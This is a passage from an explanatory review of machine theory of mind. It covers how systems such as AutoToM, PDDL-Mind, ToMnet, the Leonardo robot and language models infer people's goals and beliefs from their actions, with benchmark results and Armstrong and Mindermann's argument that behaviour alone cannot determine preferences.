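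For example, in a story from the BigToM benchmark, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey nibbles the petals without her knowledge, and she starts making a bouquet with the roses. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. AutoToM's first model contained only her observation and her belief, and gave a probability of 0.50 that she does. Its score was −0.733, just below the threshold. AutoToM then added her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. Since she would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged, the probability rose to 0.97 and the score to −0.195.

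In the original question, Mark's goal of getting a salmon is given, and AutoToM has to infer whether he thinks there is one in the microwave. From the last step alone, it put the probability that he does at 0.998, since he would otherwise have little reason to open the door. Stopping early saves a lot of computation. Using every step on MMToM-QA quadrupled the text GPT-4o had to process and raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

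However, the score rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose AutoToM's first model of the apple scene included the woman's goal but not her belief. It would assign a probability of 0.9 to her preferring apples, for a score of about −0.35, and stop there. Adding a belief that took account of the screen would correctly lower the probability to 0.5, but it would also lower the score to −0.73, so AutoToM would reject the change even if it considered it. The formula can never favour the conclusion that an action reveals nothing about a preference, even when that conclusion is right.

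AutoToM can still avoid the mistake if GPT-4o includes the belief in the first model, as it did for both Kavya and Mark. Results on MMToM-QA suggest that letting AutoToM choose what to model can lower accuracy. A version that always modelled the agent's observations and beliefs scored 79.8%, compared with 75.5% for the full system. But on MuMA-ToM, where people also reason about one another, the fixed version scored only 50.8%, compared with 81.4% for the full system. These figures come from the first version of the paper, and later papers give AutoToM's final score on MMToM-QA as 83.0%. Zhang and colleagues also report in the final version's abstract that AutoToM outperforms large reasoning models and expresses confidence much as people do.

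### A restaurant that may be closed

Language models can also do this within a simpler, fixed procedure. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) tested one on a task much like the food-truck one. A Chinese and a Mexican restaurant are open, and the agent can see from the start that the Chinese one is. It walks through a second room to a third, where it can see whether a Japanese restaurant is open, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one.

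If the Japanese restaurant turned out to be closed, the agent probably likes Japanese food best, Chinese next and Mexican least. If it was open, the walk makes little sense for an agent with firm preferences. GPT-4o wrote twenty hypotheses about the agent's tastes, which every method used. In the full method, GPT-4o estimated how likely each move was under each hypothesis, given what the agent could see from its current room. The method then used Bayes' rule to turn these estimates into a probability for each hypothesis.

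When the Japanese restaurant was closed, the full method gave the expected ranking a 48.4% probability, up from 5% at the start. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% when it worked through the whole procedure in a single response. When the restaurant was open, the full method gave the same ranking only 0.3%, while GPT-4o asked directly gave it 1.9%, slightly more than when the restaurant was closed. Two other prompting methods, ReAct and Reflexion, raised their estimates of the probability that the agent preferred Chinese food, which is what it ate.

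The same language model could therefore supply useful estimates but failed to combine them when asked directly for the answer. But Gelpí and colleagues gave it more help than AutoToM gets, because their prompt stated which restaurants were visible from each room. GPT-4o did not have to work out what the agent could see. The two versions of the task also differ in both the facts and what the agent learned, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of what the agent could see, the way the screen does in the apple scene.

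### When the agent also speaks

A person who wants help usually says something as well as acting, and an observer can treat what the person says as further evidence:

Pr(goal | action, words) ∝ Pr(words | goal) × Pr(action | goal) × Pr(goal)

This version assumes that the words and the action are independent once the goal is known. Suppose Mark asks a flatmate for a frying pan as he opens the microwave. If the probability that he would ask for one is 0.3 when he wants salmon and 0.05 when he wants an apple, his request raises the probability of salmon from 0.65 to 0.92. Neither clue is conclusive alone, and the request does not mention food. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built an assistant on this principle. It uses a language model to judge how well an instruction fits each plan the person might have, and inverse planning to judge how well the person's actions fit each plan.

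What a speaker means also depends on what they believe. If Mark asks for "the salmon in the fridge" but the salmon is in the microwave, an assistant that takes him literally would report that it can't help, while one that models his belief would bring him the salmon from the microwave.

Whether someone is helping or hindering also depends on what that person believes. Suppose Jessica tells Kevin that the beer is in the fridge, and he finds the fridge empty. If she believed what she said, she was trying to help. If she knew that the fridge was empty, she was probably trying to mislead him. MuMA-ToM, a benchmark by Haojun Shi and colleagues, has 900 questions about pairs of people who act and talk. Each question is about what one person believes, whether that person means to help or hinder the other, or what that person thinks the other wants.

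### Goals are harder than beliefs

In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models on MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, which Zhang and colleagues had also used for the first version of AutoToM. Both teams scored belief questions and goal questions separately. Yi and colleagues built a system called PDDL-Mind.

| System | Tested by | MMToM-QA, beliefs | MMToM-QA, goals | MuMA-ToM, beliefs | MuMA-ToM, goals |
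|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Zhang and colleagues | 55.7% | 32.3% | 85.3% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Zhang and colleagues | 57.0% | 44.7% | 63.0% | 66.7% |
| SimToM with GPT-4o | Zhang and colleagues | 75.7% | 26.3% | 54.6% | 43.5% |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | Zhang and colleagues | 88.7% | 62.3% | 88.3% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | Yi and colleagues | 85.3% | 43.5% | 57.8% | 31.1% |
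| Claude Sonnet 4.5, step by step | Yi and colleagues | 93.3% | 51.5% | 66.7% | 44.4% |
| PDDL-Mind with GPT-4o | Yi and colleagues | 91.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% | 92.0% |
| PDDL-Mind with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yi and colleagues | 92.7% | 89.0% | 95.6% | 82.2% |

The two teams report quite different scores for GPT-4o, so it is safer to compare scores from the same team. Yi and colleagues report human accuracy only for all questions combined, at 82.5% on MMToM-QA and 93.5% on MuMA-ToM.

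Each MMToM-QA question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered almost every belief question correctly but did no better than guessing on goals, and GPT-4o did worse than guessing on goals. SimToM, a prompting method that removes events the character doesn't know about, raised GPT-4o's accuracy on beliefs by 20 points but lowered its accuracy on goals by six points. Prompting methods that help with false-belief questions therefore may not help a model infer someone's goals.

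A score well below 50% means a model is making the same mistake repeatedly. Yi and colleagues describe one mistake that would have this effect. When Karen opened a microwave, saw chips inside and left them there, GPT-4o inferred that she was looking for chips. A model that links people to the objects mentioned alongside them would tend to make this mistake. Inverse planning avoids it by taking into account that someone who wanted the chips would have taken them.

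Jin and colleagues wrote four kinds of goal question for MMToM-QA, and not all of them require the agent's point of view. In the first, the person is heading for a place that contains the object, so an observer can answer from the true contents. In the second, the place does not contain the object, and the walk makes sense only because the person falsely believes it does. In the third, the person looks inside a container and closes it again, so the observer must update its estimate of what the person believes. The fourth asks about the goal given what the person does next. The false-belief questions are the clearest test of perspective-taking, but both teams report a single score for all four kinds, so a good score on goals could include many answers based on the true contents.

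Whenever someone in MuMA-ToM gives wrong information, the answers to the questions about helping and hindering depend on whether the speaker had a false belief, as in Jessica's case.

### Reruns in 2026

These benchmarks remain hard for newer models. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) tested several models on text versions and reported overall scores that don't separate goals from beliefs. GPT-5.4 scored 48.7% on MMToM-QA and 75.7% on MuMA-ToM, while the open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b scored 64.2% and 80.8%. Prompting GPT-5.4 to lay out the person's observations, beliefs, goals and actions before answering raised its score to 62.8% on MMToM-QA but lowered it to 64.8% on MuMA-ToM. GPT-5.4 is older than GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, so current models may do better.

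The highest-scoring 2026 systems give the language model less to do. In PDDL-Mind, the model translates the story into a formal planning language, and an ordinary program then carries out each action and records how the world changes. The model answers the question from this record. Yi and colleagues wrote the rules in advance, defining seven actions, such as opening, grabbing and telling, by what each requires and what it changes.

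With GPT-4o, the complete system averaged 88.3% on MMToM-QA and 88.8% on MuMA-ToM. Without the program's record of the world, it scored 77.4% and 79.6%. When GPT-4o wrote the rules itself, it scored 74.9% and 78.9%. Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mostly test whether a model can parse a story and keep track of events, and test reasoning about beliefs much less.

That conclusion is slightly too strong for goal questions. The rules also record which objects each person has seen and which remarks each has heard, so the program gives the model part of the person's perspective along with the state of the world. Neither of the reduced versions removes only that part. Reasoning about minds also remained a problem. Yi and colleagues examined 40 of the complete system's errors and found that 27 involved faulty reasoning about beliefs or alternatives, even though the record was correct.

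Qian and colleagues removed the language model altogether. A program with hand-written rules scored 91.3% on MMToM-QA and 93.7% on MuMA-ToM. They had refined the rules using the test stories, though not the answers, so the rules may rely on regularities in how the stories were written. The same approach scored only 6.8% on BigToM, whose stories are more varied. Adding Qwen3-32B to interpret the stories and check the program's reasoning raised that score to 95.4%. When Qian and colleagues let models overrule the program freely, accuracy fell because many of the conclusions the models rejected were correct.

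With a model included, most of the remaining errors on MuMA-ToM were about whether people meant to help or hinder others. So even a system with rules for tracking beliefs can have trouble inferring goals that concern other people.

### Inferring a belief from an action

BigToM, which Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues released in 2023, was an early test of whether language models could reason backwards from behaviour. Most of its questions ask the model to predict what a character believes or does from what she sees. The backward questions give the character's goal and action and ask what she must have believed. Goal inference uses the same calculation to find an unknown goal from a known belief.

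In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o answered 96% of forward questions correctly when the character's belief was true and 88.5% when it was false. On backward questions it scored 63.5% and 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. AutoToM raised the backward scores to 73% and 78.5%.

SimToM scored 25% on backward questions about true beliefs and 75% on those about false beliefs. A system would get the same scores if it ignored the action and answered three times out of four that the character had missed the change. Filtering a story by what the character perceived does not help when the action is the only evidence of what she perceived. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier tests of SimToM on BigToM left out the backward questions, so its high scores on those tests apply only to forward reasoning.

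### What the designers supply

AutoToM's results show that a program can infer goals from an agent's point of view, and that a language model can do much of the reasoning. Using GPT-4o, AutoToM answered 62% of MMToM-QA's goal questions correctly, compared with 32% for GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o could judge whether a given action suited a given belief and goal, but it compared the possibilities reliably only when a program made it do so.

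The results are weaker evidence that a system could do this unaided, because people supplied some of the necessary parts in every case.

| System | Candidate goals | How the world works | What the agent perceives | How beliefs and goals lead to actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Designers | Designers | Assumed to match the true state | Designers write a planner with limited foresight |
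| Gelpí and colleagues' restaurant task | GPT-4o writes twenty hypotheses | Designers describe the rooms and routes | Designers state what each room reveals | GPT-4o estimates the chance of each move |
| AutoToM | The question's answer options | GPT-4o tracks changes | GPT-4o works it out | Designers fix the possible models, and GPT-4o estimates the probabilities |
| PDDL-Mind | The question's answer options | Designers write the rules | Designers' rules record what each person saw and heard | The language model judges |
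| UserHarness | The question's answer options | Designers' rules, with a model interpreting the story | Designers' rules | Designers' rule that people act on their beliefs and goals |

AutoToM depends least on its designers, since GPT-4o works out both what happened and what the agent perceived. But it still gets help from multiple-choice questions, which list the goals to consider, only two of them on MMToM-QA. An assistant watching someone in a kitchen would have to think of the right goal itself before it could assign it a probability.

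All these systems assume that people act sensibly on their beliefs, although some allow for mistakes. This assumption is usually fair, but combined with a short list of goals it can produce confident errors. Suppose Mark is opening the cabinets to look for mould. He leaves every object where it is, just as he would if he were searching for something he hadn't found yet. A system that considers only objects as goals would keep ruling out the ones he has seen and assign more and more probability to the rest.

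## Where the observer's model of the other agent comes from

To judge whether an action suits a goal, an observer needs a model of how the agent turns beliefs and goals into actions. In Baker and colleagues' 2017 formula, this model is the factor Pr(A | B₁, D). Designers wrote it by hand for some of the systems in the last section, while others used GPT-4o's estimates. More generally, an observer can use its own decision-making as the model, apply general knowledge of how minds work, or learn from watching many agents, and this choice affects which agents it will misread.

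### Using one's own decision-making

The philosopher Robert Gordon proposed in 1986 that people understand others by simulating them. Alvin Goldman defended a similar view, and in 1998 he and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese connected it with mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action. This account is attractive because the observer can reuse the planner it already has, without a separate body of knowledge about other people's choices. It can apply what it knows about opening boxes or walking round buildings even to a situation it has never seen anyone face.

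To infer a goal by simulation, the observer has to do four things:

1. Set aside its own beliefs and goals.
2. Feed in the beliefs it attributes to the agent, along with one candidate goal.
3. Run its own planner on these inputs to see what it would do.
4. Keep the result separate from its own plans, as a prediction about the agent.

It repeats the middle two steps for each candidate goal and favours the goals whose predictions match what the agent did.

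In the apple scene, an observer that does this properly imagines wanting cake without knowing that there is any. It finds that it would take the apple anyway, so it learns nothing about the woman's tastes. If it mistakenly includes its own knowledge of the cake in the simulation, it finds that it would probably take the cake. The woman did not, so the observer makes the egocentric error of concluding that she prefers apples.

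The leak can also be partial. With the same numbers as before, the probability that she prefers apples is 0.54 if the cake leaks into one simulation in five, and 0.63 if it leaks into half of them. An observer that is reasonably unsure whether she knew about the cake should also answer 0.63, so a single answer may not be enough to tell whether an observer is leaking or just uncertain.

Simulation can fail without a leak if the agent makes decisions differently from the observer. An adult who sees a small child search the low cupboards and ignore a biscuit tin on the top shelf might infer that the child doesn't want biscuits, because an adult who wanted them would have reached for the tin. The careless agent in Alanqary and colleagues' maze would mislead a careful observer in the same way, because a careful planner that wanted the red gem would not have wasted its keys.

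Changing the beliefs or goals in the simulation will not solve this problem, because the planner itself is wrong for the agent. The adult could imagine having shorter arms, and the careful observer could limit how far ahead it plans, but only if they already knew that the child is short or that the agent is short-sighted. They can't learn this by consulting their own decision-making.

### Leonardo

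Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009), in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, built these steps into Leonardo, a robot with a roughly human upper body. Leonardo uses the same systems to control its own behaviour and to interpret a person's.

To work out what a person believes, Leonardo converts its sensor data into that person's coordinates, discards whatever the person could not see, and passes the rest to a second copy of its own belief system. This copy has the same memory for objects as the original, so if someone moves the cookies while the person is out of the room, the copy still records them in their old place.

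Leonardo's knowledge of tasks consists of schemas, each of which links a precondition, an action and a result. To get cookies from a locked box, it reasons back from the goal to opening the box, and then to unlocking it. To interpret a person, it matches their movement to one it can make, then reasons from that action towards a goal using the person's beliefs. A hand on the lock of box A suggests unlocking, then opening, then getting whatever the person thinks is inside. Leonardo stops when more than one next step would fit. It then plans how to help using its own beliefs, so it can adopt the person's goal without adopting any mistaken beliefs.

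Breazeal and colleagues tested this with a partner who was trying to open a locked box to get cookies or chips. Their robot, Leonardo, could open one of two small boxes to give the partner a matching snack. Twenty people did the same tasks without speaking and could hand over one snack each time.

| What the partner had seen | People who gave the right snack | People who gave the wrong snack |
|---|---|---|
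| Everything | 16 | 2 |
| Not the swapping of the two snacks | 14 | 3 |
| Not the swap, and the partner goes to a third box for a key | 13 | 0 |
| Not the swap, although a second partner saw it | 14 | 0 |
| The swap (this is the second partner) | 13 | 4 |

Most of the remaining people pointed, gestured or did nothing. Leonardo revealed the right snack in all five cases, though Breazeal and colleagues report only one outcome per case and no success rate over repeated trials. The last two cases meet the criterion of changed access. Both partners went to the same box, which now held the same snack, and differed only in whether they had seen the swap. Leonardo gave the first partner chips and the second cookies.

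In another test, a teacher filled the holes in a set of blocks with pegs, and a simulated version of Leonardo had to learn the rule. A barrier hid one blue block from the teacher but not from the robot, and the teacher never filled it. The robot learned to fill every hole when its perspective-taking was on, but when it was off, the robot learned to fill every hole except those in blue blocks. Without perspective-taking, it mistook the teacher's failure to see the block for a choice to leave it empty. The teacher's actions were the same both times, so the difference in what the robot learned must have come from its perspective-taking.

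The human results on this task were less clear. Of the 20 people who watched a live teacher, only six followed the robot's rule of filling every hole. That was the most popular rule, but 13 people followed rules that fitted neither interpretation.

The experimental setup made inference easier for Leonardo. Ten motion-capture cameras tracked reflective markers on the people and objects, and the designers wrote the schemas. They gave the partners tasks that these schemas covered, so the robot never had to interpret someone who did a task in a way it would not.

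### Fitting a goal to one's own policy

In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Raileanu, Denton and colleagues used simulation without writing any schemas. Their agents are neural networks that learn a policy by trial and error. The network takes in the state of the game, the agent's own goal and an estimate of the other player's goal, and outputs a probability for each move.

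In one game, two agents collect coins on an 8 × 8 grid, with four coins in each of three colours. Each agent is secretly assigned a colour, and both receive the same reward at the end:

R = (coins of one agent's colour)² + (coins of the other's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

The counts include coins that either agent picked up. If the agents have different assigned colours, collecting all eight coins in those colours earns 32, while collecting all twelve coins earns only 16. Each agent therefore does better if it works out its partner's colour early.

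After the partner moves, the agent runs its own network from the partner's position and looks for the goal that would best explain the move:

ẑ = the value of z that maximises log π(a | s_other, z, z_self)

Here a is the partner's move, s_other is the board seen from the partner's position, z is a candidate colour for the partner, and z_self is the agent's own colour. π is the agent's own policy, whose weights stay fixed while the agent adjusts z in ten small steps per turn. If the partner walks past a red coin to reach a blue one, z shifts towards blue, because the agent would have done the same if its own colour were blue.

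Across five training runs, these agents earned clearly more than agents with no model of the partner. They also beat agents that learned to predict the partner's next move without inferring a goal. A version given the partner's true colour provided an upper bound.

The formula gives the simulated partner z_self, as though it already knew the agent's colour, but the real partner has to infer that colour. This probably matters most early in a game, before the partner has seen many moves. Otherwise the game suits simulation very well. Both agents learned the same game in the same way, so each is a good model of the other. Both also see the whole board, so neither can be mistaken about where the coins are. The results are good evidence that an agent can infer goals by simulation, but they don't cover the situation in the apple scene, where the two agents have seen different things.

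### General knowledge of minds

The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argued in 1992 that a child's understanding of minds really is a theory. On this account, people understand particular cases by applying general principles, such as that people believe what they see and act to get what they want. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) note in *Machine Theory of Mind* that such a model describes beliefs and desires and leaves out the brain's physical mechanism. Its value depends on how useful it is for prediction and planning.

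A theory can cover agents that are nothing like the observer. We can predict that a moth will fly to a lamp without imagining what it would be like to want that. A theory can also take in a fact such as the child's height as another premise, whereas a simulator would have to alter its planner. The inverse-planning models in earlier sections are theories, since their designers wrote down general rules for seeing, believing and choosing and applied them to every agent. The hand-written rules in UserHarness are also a theory.

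The drawback is that someone has to supply the theory, and any false principle in it will distort every inference that relies on that principle. For example, the Boltzmann model made wrong inferences in the maze because it assumed good planning.

An observer with a sound theory can also make an egocentric error. It may know that people choose among the options they are aware of, yet falsely assume that the woman was aware of the cake. Egocentric answers, such as those common among vision-language models, therefore do not establish that a system is simulating. Simulation could explain why the errors favour the observer's own view, because a planner normally runs on its owner's beliefs. But those beliefs are also the most readily available premises for an observer reasoning from a theory, so this pattern is weak evidence for either account.

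### Learning from many agents

Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted a program to acquire its model of other agents without designers writing the principles. Their ToMnet watches many agents in a simple grid world and learns to predict what each will do next. It consists of three neural networks:

- The character network reads an agent's behaviour in past episodes and summarises what kind of agent it is.
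- The mental-state network reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode.
- The prediction network combines these summaries with the current state of the grid to predict the agent's next move, the object it will take and where it will spend its time.

During training, ToMnet learns what the agents have in common and stores this in its weights as a prior. It then uses the summary of a particular agent to adjust its predictions, so it needs only a little evidence to predict a new agent's behavior.

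The first agents with goals could see the whole grid, which contained four objects. From one past episode, ToMnet could predict which object an agent would go for in a new layout. It also took effort into account, although no one had given it a principle of efficiency. Some agents were averse to walking and usually took the nearest object. If an agent had gone out of its way for an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange again from anywhere on the grid. If it had taken a nearby green object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take whatever was closest next time.

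The next agents could see only a 5 × 5 window around themselves. They had to visit a star before taking their preferred object, and when they reached it, there was a 10% chance that the other objects would swap places. Rabinowitz and colleagues used this for a version of the Sally-Anne test. An agent sees the blue object it prefers and walks to the star, and then the objects swap. The agent usually does not turn back towards the blue object's old location if the swap happens within its window, but if the swap happens out of sight, its next move is the same as if nothing had changed.

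ToMnet received the whole grid as input, including every swap, yet it predicted both patterns in new agents. The results were much the same when its training had included no swaps. ToMnet did not learn a sharp limit to what an agent could see, and it overestimated how much distant changes would affect an agent's behaviour.

These results have a simpler explanation than an understanding of belief. In this world, an agent can see whatever is close enough, so ToMnet may have learned only that nearby changes affect behaviour and distant ones mostly don't. When the agents had windows of different sizes, ToMnet used their past behaviour to adjust its predictions, so any such rule must vary with the agent. A test to distinguish the two explanations would need a nearby object behind a screen, or a distant one that the agent had heard about.

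In a population of sighted and blind agents, ToMnet's summaries of the sighted agents fell into groups according to the object each preferred. For blind agents, it returned to its prior, which was right because their behaviour could not reveal their preferences. An observer in the apple scene should do the same on learning about the screen. But blindness was a permanent trait of those agents, whereas the woman at the table can see, so the observer has to notice that this particular screen hid the cake from her.

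A learned model's accuracy also depends on which agents it was trained on. In a simpler experiment, with agents that moved at random according to fixed probabilities, ToMnet predicted new agents better when they were of the kind it had trained on. A learned model can therefore misjudge agents unlike those in its training, just as a simulator misjudges agents unlike itself. More varied training helps, and ToMnet did well on a mixture of two kinds of agent after training on both. To predict agents' stated beliefs, it also had to be trained on their reports of where they thought each object was, and people rarely give such complete reports.

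### Learning to use a rival's view

ToMnet only observes other agents, whereas Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an agent that had to act on what another could see. They took the idea from experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee got more food when a dominant one could not see some of it. The simulated agent gains 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant agent cannot see, loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant agent can see, and loses 0.1 for each step. To decide whether to approach the food, it has to combine the food's position with the dominant agent's position and heading.

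After 20 million training steps, the best agent ate the food in 93% of cases where it was safe to do so and avoided it in 99% of cases where it was unsafe. A simple classifier could also use the network's internal activations to recover whether the dominant agent saw the food.

Labash and colleagues compared two ways of representing an agent's surroundings, either relative to its own body or as positions and headings on a fixed map. A network that only had to determine whether the dominant agent could see the food learned much faster from the map. But when the agent also had to walk to the food, it did best when both its vision and its movements were relative to its own body. The best format for inferring what another agent sees may therefore differ from the best format for using that inference to act.

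Labash and colleagues call their agent's ability "level 0", meaning level-1 behaviour that appears only after extensive practice, because chimpanzees and children solve tasks like this without being trained on them. The task did not require the agent to infer a goal, because the dominant agent did not move and only affected whether the food was safe to eat.

### Giving beliefs a separate place in the network

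A network like ToMnet may mix information about an agent's beliefs with other information. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with separate outputs for beliefs and desires. The simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 places, such as a classroom or somewhere to eat. All the places are open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that up to five are closed.

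The model uses a pedestrian's past trips, recent trips and route so far to estimate how much they like each place and whether they think it is open. It then predicts the destination using only these estimates and the current route. A researcher can therefore change an estimated belief and see how the prediction changes. The table shows how often each method predicted the right destination when pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs that did not occur in training.

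| Method | Half the route seen | Three-quarters seen |
|---|---|---|
| The place visited most often before | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Network that sees only the current route | 25.8% | 40.4% |
| Network that also sees earlier trips | 26.3% | 38.8% |
| The same, also trained to report beliefs and desires | 28.5% | 40.3% |
| Doering and colleagues' model | 34.4% | 47.9% |
| Hand-written inverse planning | 34.0% | 48.3% |

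The structured model did better than the other networks and about as well as hand-written inverse planning. This is a good result, because the structured model had to learn how the simulated pedestrians move, while inverse planning starts with the assumption that people take short routes, which fits their movement. But inverse planning relies on the route and past visits and has no variable for what a pedestrian believes. Its good performance suggests that beliefs did not matter much in this task.

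Other results support this. Removing the belief output changed the structured model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, while removing the desire output lowered it substantially. When Doering and colleagues replaced the estimated desires with a preference for a different kind of place, the predicted probability that the pedestrian was going to that kind of place rose by about 0.34. When they changed the estimated beliefs so that the pedestrian thought their real destination was closed, the predicted probability of that destination fell by only 0.015, or 0.024 for pedestrians who were not in the training data. The model was also poor at identifying which places a pedestrian thought were closed, with an F₁ score of 33%.

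The effect on new pedestrians remained when Doering and colleagues accounted for repeated trips by the same person, but the effect on familiar ones became borderline. A belief output lets researchers check whether a model uses beliefs, and this model used them only slightly. It also learned from the simulator's record of each pedestrian's beliefs and desires, which researchers do not have for real people.

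### What predicting text requires

Language models learn from many agents too, since people wrote most of their training text. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that predicting this text well leads a model to represent something of the writer's beliefs and goals. A writer's earlier sentences are evidence of these beliefs and goals, which affect what they write next. Someone who has just claimed that vegetables are sentient will probably make other claims consistent with that belief, even though few people in the training data share it.

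Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. One kind believes a set of statements A, another believes a set B, and the third believes everything in both, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements its author believes but doesn't name the author. He trained a small language model on 10,000 of these articles.

The encyclopedia as a whole is inconsistent, but the model's articles resembled the work of individual authors: 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and the rest fitted only an author who believes both. A simple classifier identified the kind of author from the model's activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. An ideal reader could do no better if the two sets are equal in size and don't overlap, and each statement is one token. Even after five statements from set A, the probability of an A author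 is only 32/33, because an author who believes both would produce such a run in one of every 32 articles. When Andreas set the model's starting activations to their average for A articles, 89% of its output was A statements. The model's output therefore depended on its representation of the author, as the argument requires.

He also cites evidence from models trained on real text. Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit in it indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing that unit's value controlled the tone of the text the model wrote. Li and colleagues changed a model's representation of a beaker from full to empty, and the model stopped writing instructions to pour it out. Lin and colleagues used a prompt that presented the answers as a careful professor's, which raised the share of truthful answers on a set of misleading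 questions from about 38% to 58%.

These results support the limited claim that some models infer some of an author's beliefs and intentions, and that this affects what the models write. Andreas says that current models only approximate the picture he describes. The beaker result may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because those texts follow one agent's observations and actions, so what the agent believes hardly ever differs from what is true in the text.

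Andreas extends his claim to people mentioned in a text, but for them he offers only sample completions. In one example, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. GPT-3 had Pat the physicist predict they would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 had Pat predict the ball would land first, and added that this was wrong. GPT-3 distinguished Pat's belief from the facts, though it could have done so because physicists in its training text tend to be right about physics.

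For goal inference, the agent of interest is usually someone the text describes, not its author. The author of the story about Liam and the radish knows that the radish is in the bottle. A model that represented only the author's beliefs would expect Liam to look there. This is the egocentric error, except that the model attributes the author's knowledge to Liam instead of the observer's. Knowing that the author wants to tell a story also wouldn't be enough to infer that Liam wants a radish. To predict the story, the model needs to represent what the author thinks Liam believes and wants.

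A language model may learn to work out what a character missed, because its training text includes many stories about people who act on mistaken beliefs. But writers often state these mistakes outright, and a model can use those statements without learning to infer the mistakes itself. This would fit Jeon and Lee's finding that GPT-3.5-Turbo did much better when the story included statements of what each character did not know.

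A language model that has learned to represent many kinds of people has one advantage over Leonardo. Prompting it to answer as a character is a kind of simulation, but it learned the planner it runs from millions of writers, so the character need not resemble the model. The model still has to be told, or work out, what the character knows. Andreas's argument does not cover a person seen only on video, who has written nothing and whom nobody has written about. To infer that person's goal, a model would have to apply what it learned from text to behaviour that no one has described.

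## What behaviour leaves undetermined even with the right perspective

An observer can test its model of another agent only against what the agent does. Even if it has worked out exactly what the woman in the apple scene could see and what she believed, it must still assume something about how her tastes lead to choices before it can infer her tastes from her choice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour can settle what to assume.

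They describe a person using a reward function, a planner and a policy. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants by giving each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner, p, takes a reward function and produces a policy, so it contains all the person's good sense, biases and blunders. The policy, π, is what the person would do in every state. A planner and a reward function fit the person's behaviour if

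p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the person's policy π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so it has nothing more to learn from watching. It still cannot recover the reward function R, because every reward function is compatible with π if the planner ignores the reward and simply outputs π. This is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name the first one, which could be 3, 4 or −3.

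Suppose the woman knew about the cake and took the apple. These pairs all fit:

| Reward function | Planner | What the pair implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| R, the intended one | p, the intended one | She likes apples better and usually picks what she likes |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the highest immediate reward | She wants only to do what she does |
| 0 for everything | Outputs π whatever the reward | She wants nothing and acts this way anyway |
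| −R | −p | She likes cake better and usually picks what she likes less |

In the last row, −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. The two sign changes therefore cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

An assistant that settled on this pair would predict her perfectly and keep bringing her the wrong food. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues on how far short such an assistant can fall. If it cannot rule out any reward function, then for any policy it follows, some reward function makes it fall short of the best outcome by at least half as much as the worst policy could.

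### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, and Armstrong and Mindermann considered whether that preference would help here. They measured a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Given any pair that fits, a short program can run the planner on the reward to get π, then build the second or third row of the table from π. The pairs in those rows are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits. The proof assumes a programming language in which basic steps like these are short to write.

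Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the second and third rows, but it would still allow mixtures that follow one of them in some states and the other in the rest.

The argument also depends on the intended pair being more complex than these rivals, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer only as a conjecture. They point out that a full account of someone's biases would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for separating wants from mistakes.

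These points show that the intended pair is complicated, but a long program can still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour. If people's behaviour comes from wants and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program for π might contain both. The second and third rows would then be slightly longer than the intended pair, and the conjecture would be false.

That would not rule out the reversed pair, which is about as complex as the intended one in any case. A prior that halves a pair's probability for each extra bit might slightly favour one of them, but which one, and by how much, would depend on the programming language, not on anything the person did.

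### Beliefs add another unknown

In this scheme, a false belief is one of many things that can make a planner fall short. Bayesian theory of mind models it separately, which describes people better but gives the observer a third thing to infer. The woman's taking the apple now has at least three possible explanations: she may prefer apples, she may prefer cake but not have known about it, or she may prefer cake, have known about it and chosen badly. The earlier calculations compared the first two and allowed for the third only as a slip with a probability of 0.1.

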